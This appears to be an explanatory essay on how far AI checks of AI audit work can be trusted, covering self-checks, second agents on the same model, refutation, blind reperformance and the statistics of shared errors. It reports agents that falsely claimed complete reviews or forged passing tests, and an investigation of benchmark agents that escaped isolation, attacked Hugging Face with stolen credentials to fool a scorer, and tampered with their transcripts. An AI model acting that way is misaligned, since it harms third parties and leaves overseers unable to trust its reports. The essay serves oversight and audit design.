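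A false report of a check is easier to catch than most errors if someone has kept a record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with that record, using a list of known kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that balances misses against false flags, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

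### When self-checks work

Self-checks are most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Solving an equation may take many steps, but checking the solution only requires putting it back into the equation. A model that made a mistake while solving the equation could easily do this check correctly.

In the invoice audit, comparing two invoices is easier than finding a duplicate among 10,000. A self-check could therefore expose a false finding among the 14, but confirming that there are no other duplicates is no easier than the original search.

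Jin and colleagues tried to make checking medical images easier by narrowing the question. The model first identified a small visual difference that would separate its answer from a rival one. A new session then examined the image for that difference alone, without seeing either answer. This improved on the ordinary self-check by catching 24% of the wrong answers that check had accepted, but it missed the rest and overturned 12% of the right ones.

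Training can also improve self-checks, so their current weakness is not a fixed property of language models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practising that task, and better at assessing other models' solutions. It is less clear how far such training would help with audit judgements, which often have no agreed answer to train on.

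The strongest case for self-checks comes from software, where an agent can run its code. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked the first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks. Agents operating computers through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test exposes an error that the agent missed when reasoning, and a passing test confirms the repair.

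Kraishan's results help explain why this works. A test can turn a plausible wrong result into an explicit error message, which agents rarely ignore. The test result also doesn't depend on what the agent assumed. An agent may assume that its code creates the missing tables, but the database will still return an error if they aren't there.

When an agent tests its work by running a program, the check is no longer purely a self-check. The decisive evidence comes from running the program, and anyone else could run the same test without trusting the agent. Likewise, an AI auditor that gets a statement directly from the bank is relying on the bank's records rather than rereading its own report.

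An agent can influence the outcome of its own check because it may choose the test and interpret the result. If it misunderstands the task and writes the test with the same misunderstanding, the test can pass even though the work is wrong. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote mock solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks where no automatic check could expose them. A reader therefore needs the test and its original output, as well as the agent's statement that it passed.

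### What "I have verified this" tells a reader

Without supporting records, a system's statement "I have verified this" is weak evidence that it checked at all. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in another 409. Even if they had also claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of such claims would have been true. The proportion would probably be higher on easier tasks, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording of a claim how easy the task was.

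An AI auditor's report of a problem in its own work is usually more informative than its assurance that the work is sound. If it writes that it could not open the December shipping log, or that its self-check found a mistake, the reader knows where to look next. A self-check that finds nothing gives no such lead. That result is expected when the work is right, but also when the checker relies on the same mistaken premise as the original work or lacks the same evidence.

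A system's statement that it checked its work can also leave unclear what it checked. For the invoice report, "I have verified this" might mean that the AI auditor reread its list, added up the 14 amounts again, or compared each payment with a bank statement. Rereading mostly catches writing mistakes, and adding up the amounts again catches errors in the total. Only the comparison with the bank's records is evidence of whether the company paid twice.

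It would be more useful for the AI auditor to state what it compared and attach the results. For the 14 duplicates, it would provide the bank statement, the payments it matched to the statement, and any it couldn't match. For the claim that there are no others, it would provide the number of invoices it searched out of the 10,000, the search rule, and a record of the files it opened. A reader could then repeat the comparison or find a gap in it.

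## What does a second agent running on the same model add?

A second agent on the same model is a separate run of that model with its own instructions. It starts without the conversation that produced the audit report. This helps because models judge their own work more leniently when it appears in the same conversation. But the second agent has the same training as the AI auditor, so it tends to misread the same documents in the same way. If it works from the same incomplete export, it will also lack the same invoices.

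How much a second agent adds depends mainly on what it receives and what it has to do. In the invoice example, one of the 14 reported duplicates is false, because the supplier delivered the same goods twice, and the report misses seven real duplicates. The company could have a second agent check the report in any of three ways.

| Design | What the agent receives | What it can find | What it usually can't find |
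|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-session review | The report | Wrong totals, contradictions, a remedy that doesn't fit the cause | The false duplicate; the seven missing ones |
| Refutation | Each finding, with the records behind it | The false duplicate; weak arguments about the cause | Duplicates that the report doesn't list |
| Blind reperformance | All the source records and the audit question, but not the report | The false duplicate; some of the missing ones | Mistakes the model makes every time; gaps in the records |

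### Rereading the report in a fresh session

A fresh session that receives only the report can check whether the report makes sense. It can add up the 14 amounts and notice if one invoice appears twice. It might also notice that the stated cause is the matching rule, but the recommendation is a second approval for payments to recently changed bank details. If an honest supplier sent the same bill twice under slightly different numbers, its bank details wouldn't have changed, and the company would still pay both.

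The agent can't detect that one of the 14 pairs reflects two deliveries, because the delivery notes aren't in the report. It also can't find the seven missing duplicates.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, measured how many errors such a reader finds. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed each piece in a new session that contained only the finished text. It found 27% of the planted errors. On average it reported 4.5 problems per piece, of which 1.4 matched planted errors. Some of the other reports may describe real mistakes that Song didn't plant.

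Reviewing a piece in the session that produced it worked about as well as reviewing it in a fresh session. On a measure that balances misses against false findings, the fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fresh session found 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the contradictions, but only 19% of the places where something necessary was missing. Song didn't test whether these differences were significant, but one would expect a reader who has only the text to miss omissions more often, because the missing material isn't there to notice.

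The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song later went back to the records and found that in one of the three rounds of same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The AI session managing the experiment had transcribed the reviews without keeping the raw output, so Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions came from the reviewer. Without that round, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. An audit department that lets an agent write up its own reviews could have the same problem.

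The experiment gives stronger evidence that a reviewer should not see earlier conclusions. When the model reviewed its work a second time in the same session, with its first review still in view, it scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song combined the results of two fresh sessions that hadn't seen each other's notes. Together they found 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for one. Song also describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director worked in sequence. The later agents could see the earlier conclusions and simply agreed with them.

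These results come from a single researcher and an older model, and a current model would probably find more errors. They still suggest a second reader on the same model is worth having if it works without the first reader's notes. Even then, the two readers together missed more than half of the errors.

### Telling an agent to refute the findings

A reviewer can approve a finding without doing much, but a refuter has to look for a reason it is wrong. In the invoice audit, the refuter would search the company's records for an innocent explanation for each pair of invoices. The delivery notes provide one for the false duplicate, because they show two deliveries.

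In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a refuter when auditing benchmark graders, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a test task. Like a faulty control, a faulty grader can let bad work through. On one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 tasks and reported 723 findings.

Of these, 715 cited code that exists. A separate agent, the refuter, saw only the finding and the source code. It could reject a finding on any of six grounds:

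- The auditor had misread the code.
- Nothing could reach the part of the code in question.
- Another check would step in first.
- The behaviour was intended.
- The auditor had invented numbers.
- The auditor had overstated the severity.

Any doubt was enough to reject a finding, and only 158 survived.

The team then tested 70 of the surviving findings by experiment. To test a finding that a grader would accept a certain kind of bad work, they produced such work and ran the grader on it. Of the 70 findings, 36 proved right and two proved wrong. One test failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because even the benchmark's own reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's setup.

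In one confirmed fault, of a kind that would be familiar to an auditor, the grader compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

The tests gave a clear answer for only 38 of the 158 surviving findings, and 36 of those 38 were right. Findings that can be turned into tests may be more likely to be right, so this rate may not hold for the other 120. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the findings that the refuter rejected, so nobody knows how many real faults it threw out, or how much more accurate the survivors were than the original list.

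Among the AI auditor's rejected findings, 83% described intended behaviour or overstated how serious a problem was, and only 4% contained invented numbers or misread code. In most of them, the auditor described the code correctly but judged it too harshly. The equivalent error in the invoice audit would be reporting two real payments as duplicates when the contract provides for payment in two equal instalments.

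Zhang and colleagues don't say which model ran the auditor or the refuter. Both may have run on the same model, but the audit can't show that refutation works when they do. The audit better supports following refutation with an experiment.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a method for finding software defects in which agents try to refute each reported defect. The paper concludes that this catches errors of reasoning but not errors about how the software actually behaves. In one case, more than 80 agents endorsed a security flaw that didn't exist, and a single test disproved it. The paper attributes the agents' error to assumptions they shared.

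Refuters can also agree to reject a true finding. In another case from *Refute-or-Promote*, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, and the finding survived only because a person overruled them. The method had several safeguards against false findings, but only that person could restore a true one the agents had rejected.

When an agent is assigned to refute findings, its objections need checking too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, has Claude Opus 4.8 propose results and OpenAI's Codex look for flaws in them. Although Codex comes from a different developer, many of its objections are wrong. For example, it flags standard conventions as errors or asks for more generality than the result needs. Its good objections give a concrete counterexample or identify a specific step that doesn't follow.

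An audit department could require the same of its refuter. To remove a pair of invoices from the report, the refuter would have to cite the second delivery note, which a person can look up, rather than just suggest that the supplier may have delivered twice. This matters more when the refuter shares a model with the AI auditor, because the delivery note is equally good evidence whichever model found it.

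This rule is stricter for the refuter than the one in the Veritas audit, where any doubt removed a finding. Rejecting on any doubt suits a company about to accuse its suppliers of fraud, which wants to be sure of each case. It is much less suitable for a company trying to find all its losses, because it will discard some real duplicates along with the false ones.

Neither rule helps find the seven missing duplicates if the refuter sees only the 14 findings. The company could instead ask it to refute the claim that there are no other duplicates. The refuter would then have to search the other invoices, and one more duplicate would disprove the claim. Finding none would support the claim only weakly, because the model may have overlooked the same invoices twice.

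### Redoing the audit blind

In blind reperformance, the second agent receives the 10,000 invoices, the bank records, the delivery notes and the policy, but not the report. It also shouldn't receive the AI auditor's search rule, or it will miss whatever the rule misses. Its only instruction should be to find the invoices the company paid twice.

Suppose the second agent lists 16 duplicates, made up of 12 of the AI auditor's 14 and four new ones. A simple program can compare the lists and pick out the six cases on which they differ. A person then checks only those six and finds that five are real duplicates and one is the second delivery. The company now knows about 17 of its 20 duplicates.

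This example is favourable. If the model tends to mistake a repeat delivery for a duplicate, the false finding will appear on both lists and nobody will check it. This is false agreement, in which two checkers accept the same false claim. The three duplicates that both agents missed also cause no disagreement. If the export had stopped at row 8,000, the lists would not differ as a result, because both agents would have searched the same 8,000 invoices.

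How often a model repeats its own mistake varies widely. The small models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images did so 79% of the time. The audit test by Huang and colleagues allows a rough estimate for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, on more relevant work. It failed about 14 of the 45 workpapers on a typical attempt, including the six it never got right. Its pass rates imply that a second blind attempt would succeed on at most about five of those 14.

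In those five cases, the company would have a correct workpaper to compare with the faulty one, though it wouldn't know in advance which was which. In the other nine or more, both would be wrong. Comparing them could still reveal a problem if their errors differed, for example if one used the wrong bank statement and the other left out a shipment.

An instruction isn't enough to keep the second agent blind to the first report, because an agent with access to the whole audit folder may open the report anyway. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem in the main part of their project, where agents wrote new graders and had to be kept from seeing the correct answers. They kept the answers out of the part of the software that the agents used, instead of telling the agents not to look. For an invoice audit, the company could give the second agent a separate workspace and a read-only copy of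 the source records.

Blind reperformance takes the most work of the three designs, because the second agent repeats the whole job. An AI agent can often do that in minutes, though, so most of the added work is likely to be the human time spent settling disagreements, which grows with the number of disagreements rather than the number of invoices.

### The regulator's view of same-model review

The FRC lists review by a second language model as one way to reduce errors. It notes that different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one can spot issues that another misses. It adds that the same model can also review its earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities and objectives, "enabling meaningful review".

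Different instructions change what an agent looks for. An agent asked to find duplicates has reason to treat two similar invoices as suspicious, while one asked for innocent explanations has reason to open the delivery notes. If the AI auditor never opened those notes, the second agent's review adds new evidence, and it hardly matters that both run on the same model.

New instructions help less when the problem lies in the model. The FRC attributes some faulty output to the limits of a model's training data and capacity, which a different prompt does not change. If the model wrongly treats a reply to the supplier's email as verification of new bank details, it may make the same mistake as a critic.

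The FRC makes the narrower claim that having one model attempt a task several times makes the result less sensitive to chance variation between attempts, and that using different models reduces the risk further. This fits the experiments better than the broader claim about review, because a second run can correct some of a model's occasional failures but probably not its consistent ones.

It also warns of amplification, where a small error by one component grows as others process it. A reviewer that accepts the AI auditor's description of events and builds on it can produce a worse result than no review would. That happened in an investigation of AI agents in August 2026.

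### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit specified software flaws. Some tasks could not be completed using the permitted method. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could fool it.

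Three outside researchers examined what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

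The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. The researchers therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR estimates it was worth about $400,000.

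GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced the rest. METR took no payment and had agreed the questions with OpenAI in advance, so the human investigators were independent. But OpenAI had supplied the evidence, and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model that was used to read it.

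#### Charitable readings

According to METR, the analysis agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged it substantially misleading.

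The researchers then had another analysis agent review the same conduct. It replied that the original account might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from "the board" and, for all it knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

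In an invoice audit, a reviewer would make the same mistake if it cleared a payment because a second employee had signed it, when that employee was part of the fraud. The second signature is real, but it doesn't show that the payment was legitimate. The refuter in the Veritas audit could also have raised the objection, since overstated severity was among its grounds for rejection. If any doubt had been enough to reject a finding, a true finding of deception would have disappeared from the report.

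METR saw no sign that either agent was lying, but it could not rule out deception elsewhere and wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had knowingly taken part in the unwanted activity, and the researchers worried that reading about agents colluding might make the analysis agents more likely to collude.

The investigation can't establish whether the model was biased in favour of models like itself. Most of the transcripts came from another model, and METR reports no comparison with analyst models from a different developer. Those models might be just as likely to accept the viewpoint of whatever they read. But the case does show that a second opinion from the same model can make a judgement less accurate.

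#### Errors that surfaced late

The analysis agents also made some plainer errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims turned out to be unsupported when checked more closely.

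The agents also missed problems that a more specific search later found. Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with parts of their own transcripts, and an early search for deception did not detect this. The researchers noticed examples during follow-up work and ran a search specifically for tampering, which found at least 96 affected transcripts but still missed some known cases.

This supports part of the FRC's argument, because the same model did much better when it had a different objective. But the researchers had to know what to ask for. A second agent with the original instructions might also have reported finding no tampering.

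Results also depended on what conduct counted. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and counted some related conduct, gave figures around 50%.

Checking the analysis by hand was hard. A message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. For several of the twelve full searches, the researchers had no time to read much of the analysis. They checked selected passages themselves but had to defer substantially to the agents.

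A small result was much easier to check. A search for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack returned ten cases. The researchers went through them and concluded that only three to six were real. They could not do the same for the transcripts in which the search had found nothing.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti. But METR also says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Three people could not have read that much text in six days, so the practical alternative was a far smaller investigation.

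#### Checks by random sampling

The researchers made their most convincing checks without asking an agent whether the analysis was right. On their second visit, they wanted to know whether the roughly 285 transcripts they then had covered most of the attack, so they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each one was written. Auditors test accounts for completeness in the same way.

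The agent could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15, so the agent had missed half of those that could be found. OpenAI also repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Both results indicated that the 285 transcripts left out much of the activity, which rereading them would not have revealed. OpenAI then provided the larger set.

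When the researchers repeated the test on the full collection, the agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the likely author of six more. An agent still did the searching, but each successful trace pointed to a specific place in a transcript that a person could check.

The researchers also tested their timeline. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the analysis agents helped estimate those from clues such as a clock reading in an agent's output. To check the method, the researchers removed about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, but the test over-represented stretches with many clues. Elsewhere, the estimated times could be wrong by hours.

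OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions for them. The timeline's ten times taken directly from clues were accurate to within seconds, and its ten estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but the true times came from OpenAI's own records, so checking against them could have revealed errors in the timeline even if every analysis agent had approved it.

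## How much protection is lost when two checkers share errors?

Suppose a company tests two AI checkers by planting 1,000 faults in its records, and each checker misses 100. If their errors are unrelated, the second catches 90 of the first one's 100 misses, but if they miss the same faults, it catches none. Most real pairs probably fall in between.

### The chance that both miss a fault

The two checkers have miss rates *pA* and *pB*, both 0.1 here. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is *pA* · *pB* = 0.1 × 0.1, so both miss an average of 10 faults in 1,000.

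If they tend to miss the same faults, the true figure is higher, and the difference is the covariance of the two misses. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of something that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Multiplying the correlation ρ back by the two standard deviations gives

Pr(both miss) = *pA* · *pB* + ρ · √(*pA*(1 − *pA*) · *pB*(1 − *pB*)).

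Ghanem and Al-Bander use this formula to estimate what an audit loses when the auditor shares components with the system it audits. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root in the formula is 0.09. With ρ at about 0.44, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.039 = 0.049. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100 and the second catches only 51 of those, so 49 get past both.

They also consider a case in which 90% of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both checkers. The second checker then catches about 10 of the 100. The 90% is an assumption they chose to represent two agents from the same model family.

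Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 0.44 from the rounded figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how often nine language models made the same errors when judging text. The average correlation in that study was 0.39, at which the second checker would catch about 55 of the 100. Both correlations are only a rough guide because judging text isn't auditing.

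At a correlation of 0.44, a fault that the first checker missed has a 49% chance of getting past the second. A second checker with unrelated errors could miss 49% of all faults and be equally useful. If it missed only 30%, it would catch 70 of every 100 faults that the first checker missed. A company can therefore get more protection from a mediocre second checker with different weaknesses than from an excellent one with the same weaknesses as the first.

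However, two checkers can share weaknesses even when the correlation between their errors is low. Checkers with different miss rates cannot reach ρ = 1, because the worse one must miss some faults that the better one catches. If one misses 10% and the other 20%, the highest possible correlation is 0.67, and at that level the worse checker catches nothing that the better one misses.

A second check that misses every error the first one missed can even do harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Taiko Toeda showing that such a check raises the error rate among the items it passes if it also rejects any good ones. Suppose the first checker approves 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. If the second catches none of the 100 but wrongly blocks 500 honest payments, the fraud rate among the remaining payments rises from 1% to 1.05%. The increase is small, but the company also has to investigate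 500 false alarms.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A company might respond by adding more checkers. Survey statisticians have a standard way to work out how much this helps, because they face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike.

Score each checker 1 if it misses a fault and 0 if it catches it, then average the scores of all *n* checkers. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of that average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because each checker's errors overlap with those of the *n* − 1 others. The effective number of votes is the number of unrelated checkers whose average would have the same variance:

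effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Checkers | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.44 | ρ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The last column shows the assumed case in which 90% of misses have a common cause. Twenty-one such checkers provide barely more protection than one.

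Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge labels for online shopping data, found that 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to about 2.6. At that correlation, adding more judges like them could not raise the figure above 2.8. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it is equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it contains.

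The number of effective votes measures how steady a panel's average verdict is, not how many faults get past all its checkers. If two panels each have two effective votes, one can still let through several times as many faults as the other, depending on why their members make the same errors.

### The common-cause model

One reason is that something they share fails, such as scanning software that drops the second page of every invoice.

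Reliability engineers describe such failures with the beta-factor model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to auditors. In this model, a fraction γ of faults defeats every checker that has the shared component. Each checker misses any other fault with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The miss rate of a single checker is then γ + (1 − γ)*q*, and the chance that *k* checkers all miss a fault is

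γ + (1 − γ)*qᵏ*.

The beta factor, β, is the share of one checker's misses that come from the common cause.

For checkers with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, γ is about 0.046 and *q* is about 0.056. Every checker misses about 46 of the 1,000 planted faults. A single checker also misses about 54 of the others, while two checkers together miss about three of the others. With a third checker, almost none of the others get through. Adding more checkers after that gains almost nothing, because they all miss the same 46 faults.

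However many checkers are added, at least those 46 faults will remain if they all share the faulty component. Adding just one checker whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would leave only 10. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that such a checker is an ideal that nobody can readily obtain.

Checkers often share more than one component, and each raises the floor on the rate of missed faults. Suppose the shared language model causes every checker to miss 3% of faults, and the shared scanning software causes every checker to miss 2%. If the two causes are unrelated, the floor is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or 4.9%. Using different language models but keeping the shared software would lower the floor to 2%.

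In the example with 46 common misses, β is 0.46. Ghanem and Al-Bander contrast this with the international safety standard IEC 61508, which gives expected values of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. By that standard, the language models look roughly ten or more times worse than good engineering practice. However, *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data on redundant hardware that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. Compared with those data, 0.46 is still bad, but only slightly above the range.

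Littlewood also questions whether β stays the same as components improve. Common faults might be different in kind, so that improving each component mainly removes the failures that aren't common. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. If this is true of AI checkers, better models could make a second check less useful. Suppose a new model misses only 60 of the 1,000 faults, but those 60 still include all 46 common ones. A second copy would then catch about 13 of the 60, or 22%, compared with 51% before. The audit would still be slightly better overall, because 47 faults would get past both checkers instead of 49.

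### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers dealt with the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions rarely making the same mistake. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing critical software by running two versions and treating matching outputs as correct. A company does much the same if it compares two AI auditors' lists of recommendations and investigates only the differences.

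*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

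Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. More than half of those 1,255 inputs caused at least three versions to fail, and two caused eight to fail.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected more than one version. Four of the student programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of these cases. The students hadn't copied these mistakes from each other or from the specification. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis occurred at both universities,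 and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

Knight and Leveson wrote that their result applied to one program and didn't show that N-version programming fails, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Many people nevertheless took it as a reason to give up on the method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three versions from the same experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times more reliable than single versions. Yet some groups of three were considerably worse than some single versions, and someone with only one group can't tell from the average whether it is one of the worse ones.

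*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 versions produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Some pairs often failed together even though they were written by different agents or in different programming languages.

### Why separate work fails in the same places

The students' versions failed together because some inputs were harder than others, not because they shared components in the sense of the common-cause model. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the mathematics of such joint failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programmers who might write a program and asked what share of them would get a particular input wrong. Later authors call this share the input's difficulty, θ.

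The same reasoning applies to checkers and faults. If two checkers work separately, the chance that both miss a fault of difficulty θ is θ². Over all faults, the chance that both miss is the average of θ², which equals

(average θ)² + the variance of θ.

The first term is the *p*² expected for unrelated errors. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Faults in any realistic audit vary in difficulty, so two checkers drawn from the same population will miss the same faults more often than they would by chance, even if they never communicate and share no components.

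Suppose 900 of the 1,000 planted faults are easy, and a checker misses one in 30 of them. The other 100 are hard, perhaps because the duplicate invoice has a different supplier name, and a checker misses 70% of those. Each checker misses 30 easy faults and 70 hard ones, 100 in all. Two checkers both miss one easy fault and 49 hard ones. This total of 50 is almost exactly what the common-cause model gave, but here any checker might catch any fault, so adding checkers keeps helping. Three checkers all miss 34 faults, and nine all miss four.

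These figures count a fault as caught if even one checker reports it. Under a majority vote, adding checkers can cause more faults to be missed, because most checkers miss a typical hard fault and outvote the few that find it. In this example, three checkers voting by majority miss about 81 faults, and nine miss about 90. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added. Accepting every checker's flags avoids this problem but lets false findings accumulate. If nine checkers each wrongly flag 5% of sound items, and their errors are unrelated, together they flag 37% of the sound items.

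Even when extra versions helped, they helped less than engineers had expected. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it would take 17 versions to match the reliability of five that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the spread of difficulty, so they assumed it in these examples. They also doubted that a single correlation could capture how failures depend on one another, since the dependence probably varies from input to input.

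The result is better if the checkers work in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, where what is hard for one may be easy for another. The covariance between the two sets of difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative.

Suppose 100 faults are also hard for the second checker, but not the same 100. Each checker still misses 100 faults in total, but only about six get past both. That is fewer than the 10 for unrelated errors, because each checker catches most of the faults that are hard for the other.

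Nobody should count on negative correlation between checkers' errors without measuring it, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify claiming it in a real application. They also warn that a very different second method may be so much less reliable that two copies of the better method would work better. When the methods are about equally good on average and one detection is enough, in theory it is best to use all of them, as evenly as possible. For five checkers of three types, that means a split of two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

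### Whether the floor exists

In the two examples, a pair of checkers misses the same number of faults, but for different reasons. Adding a third checker is nearly useless in one example, while in the other it catches about a third of the faults the first two missed. Someone who has tested only pairs can't tell which situation they are in.

Littlewood illustrates the two extremes with a pair of emergency cooling pumps that each fail 10% of the time. If those failures all occur because one set of conditions in ten stops any pump of that type, both pumps fail together 10% of the time and the second adds no protection. If all conditions are equally hard on the pumps, both fail only 1% of the time. When a design fault stops every pump under certain conditions, the chance of all the pumps failing together can't fall below the chance of those conditions occurring, however many pumps are added.

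Data on pairs determine only the average difficulty and its variance. Toeda, who repeated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, objected that many distributions of difficulty have the same average and variance, including some with no floor. In Toeda's alternative, difficulty varies smoothly from fault to fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now treat their floor of about 46 faults as the highest that fits the data on pairs.

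The table compares the possibilities. It shows how many of the 1,000 faults get past every checker.

| Checkers | Unrelated errors | Common cause | Varying difficulty, no floor | Varying difficulty, floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 1 | 47 | 32 | 33 |
| 9 | Under 1 | 46 | 9 | 15 |

At least three checkers are needed to distinguish the common-cause model from Toeda's alternative. If three checkers all miss the same 47 of the 1,000 faults, there is probably a high floor; if they all miss the same 32 or so, there is either a low floor or none. Three checkers aren't enough to tell a low floor from none, because the expected counts are 32 and 33, and chance typically moves such a count by five or six faults. With nine checkers the expected counts are 9 and 15, but establishing that difference with confidence would take more than 1,000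 faults.

Whether a third checker of the same kind is worth paying for depends on the floor. If the floor is near 46, the third checker is almost worthless and the company should look for a different kind. If there is no floor, the third checker catches 17 of the 49 faults that got past the first two, which may be well worth a few minutes of computing time.

All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The floor for these judges on these items is therefore at most about 5%, but it could be much lower, because a tenth judge might have got some of the 51 right. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which looks more like a shared tendency than a scattering of hard cases.

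Such a count also depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong on an item, nine judges that answer correctly will all be counted as making the same error. In an audit, shared errors can go unnoticed, because a fault that every checker misses leaves no disagreement to investigate. The company in the example can count those faults only because it planted them.

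## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

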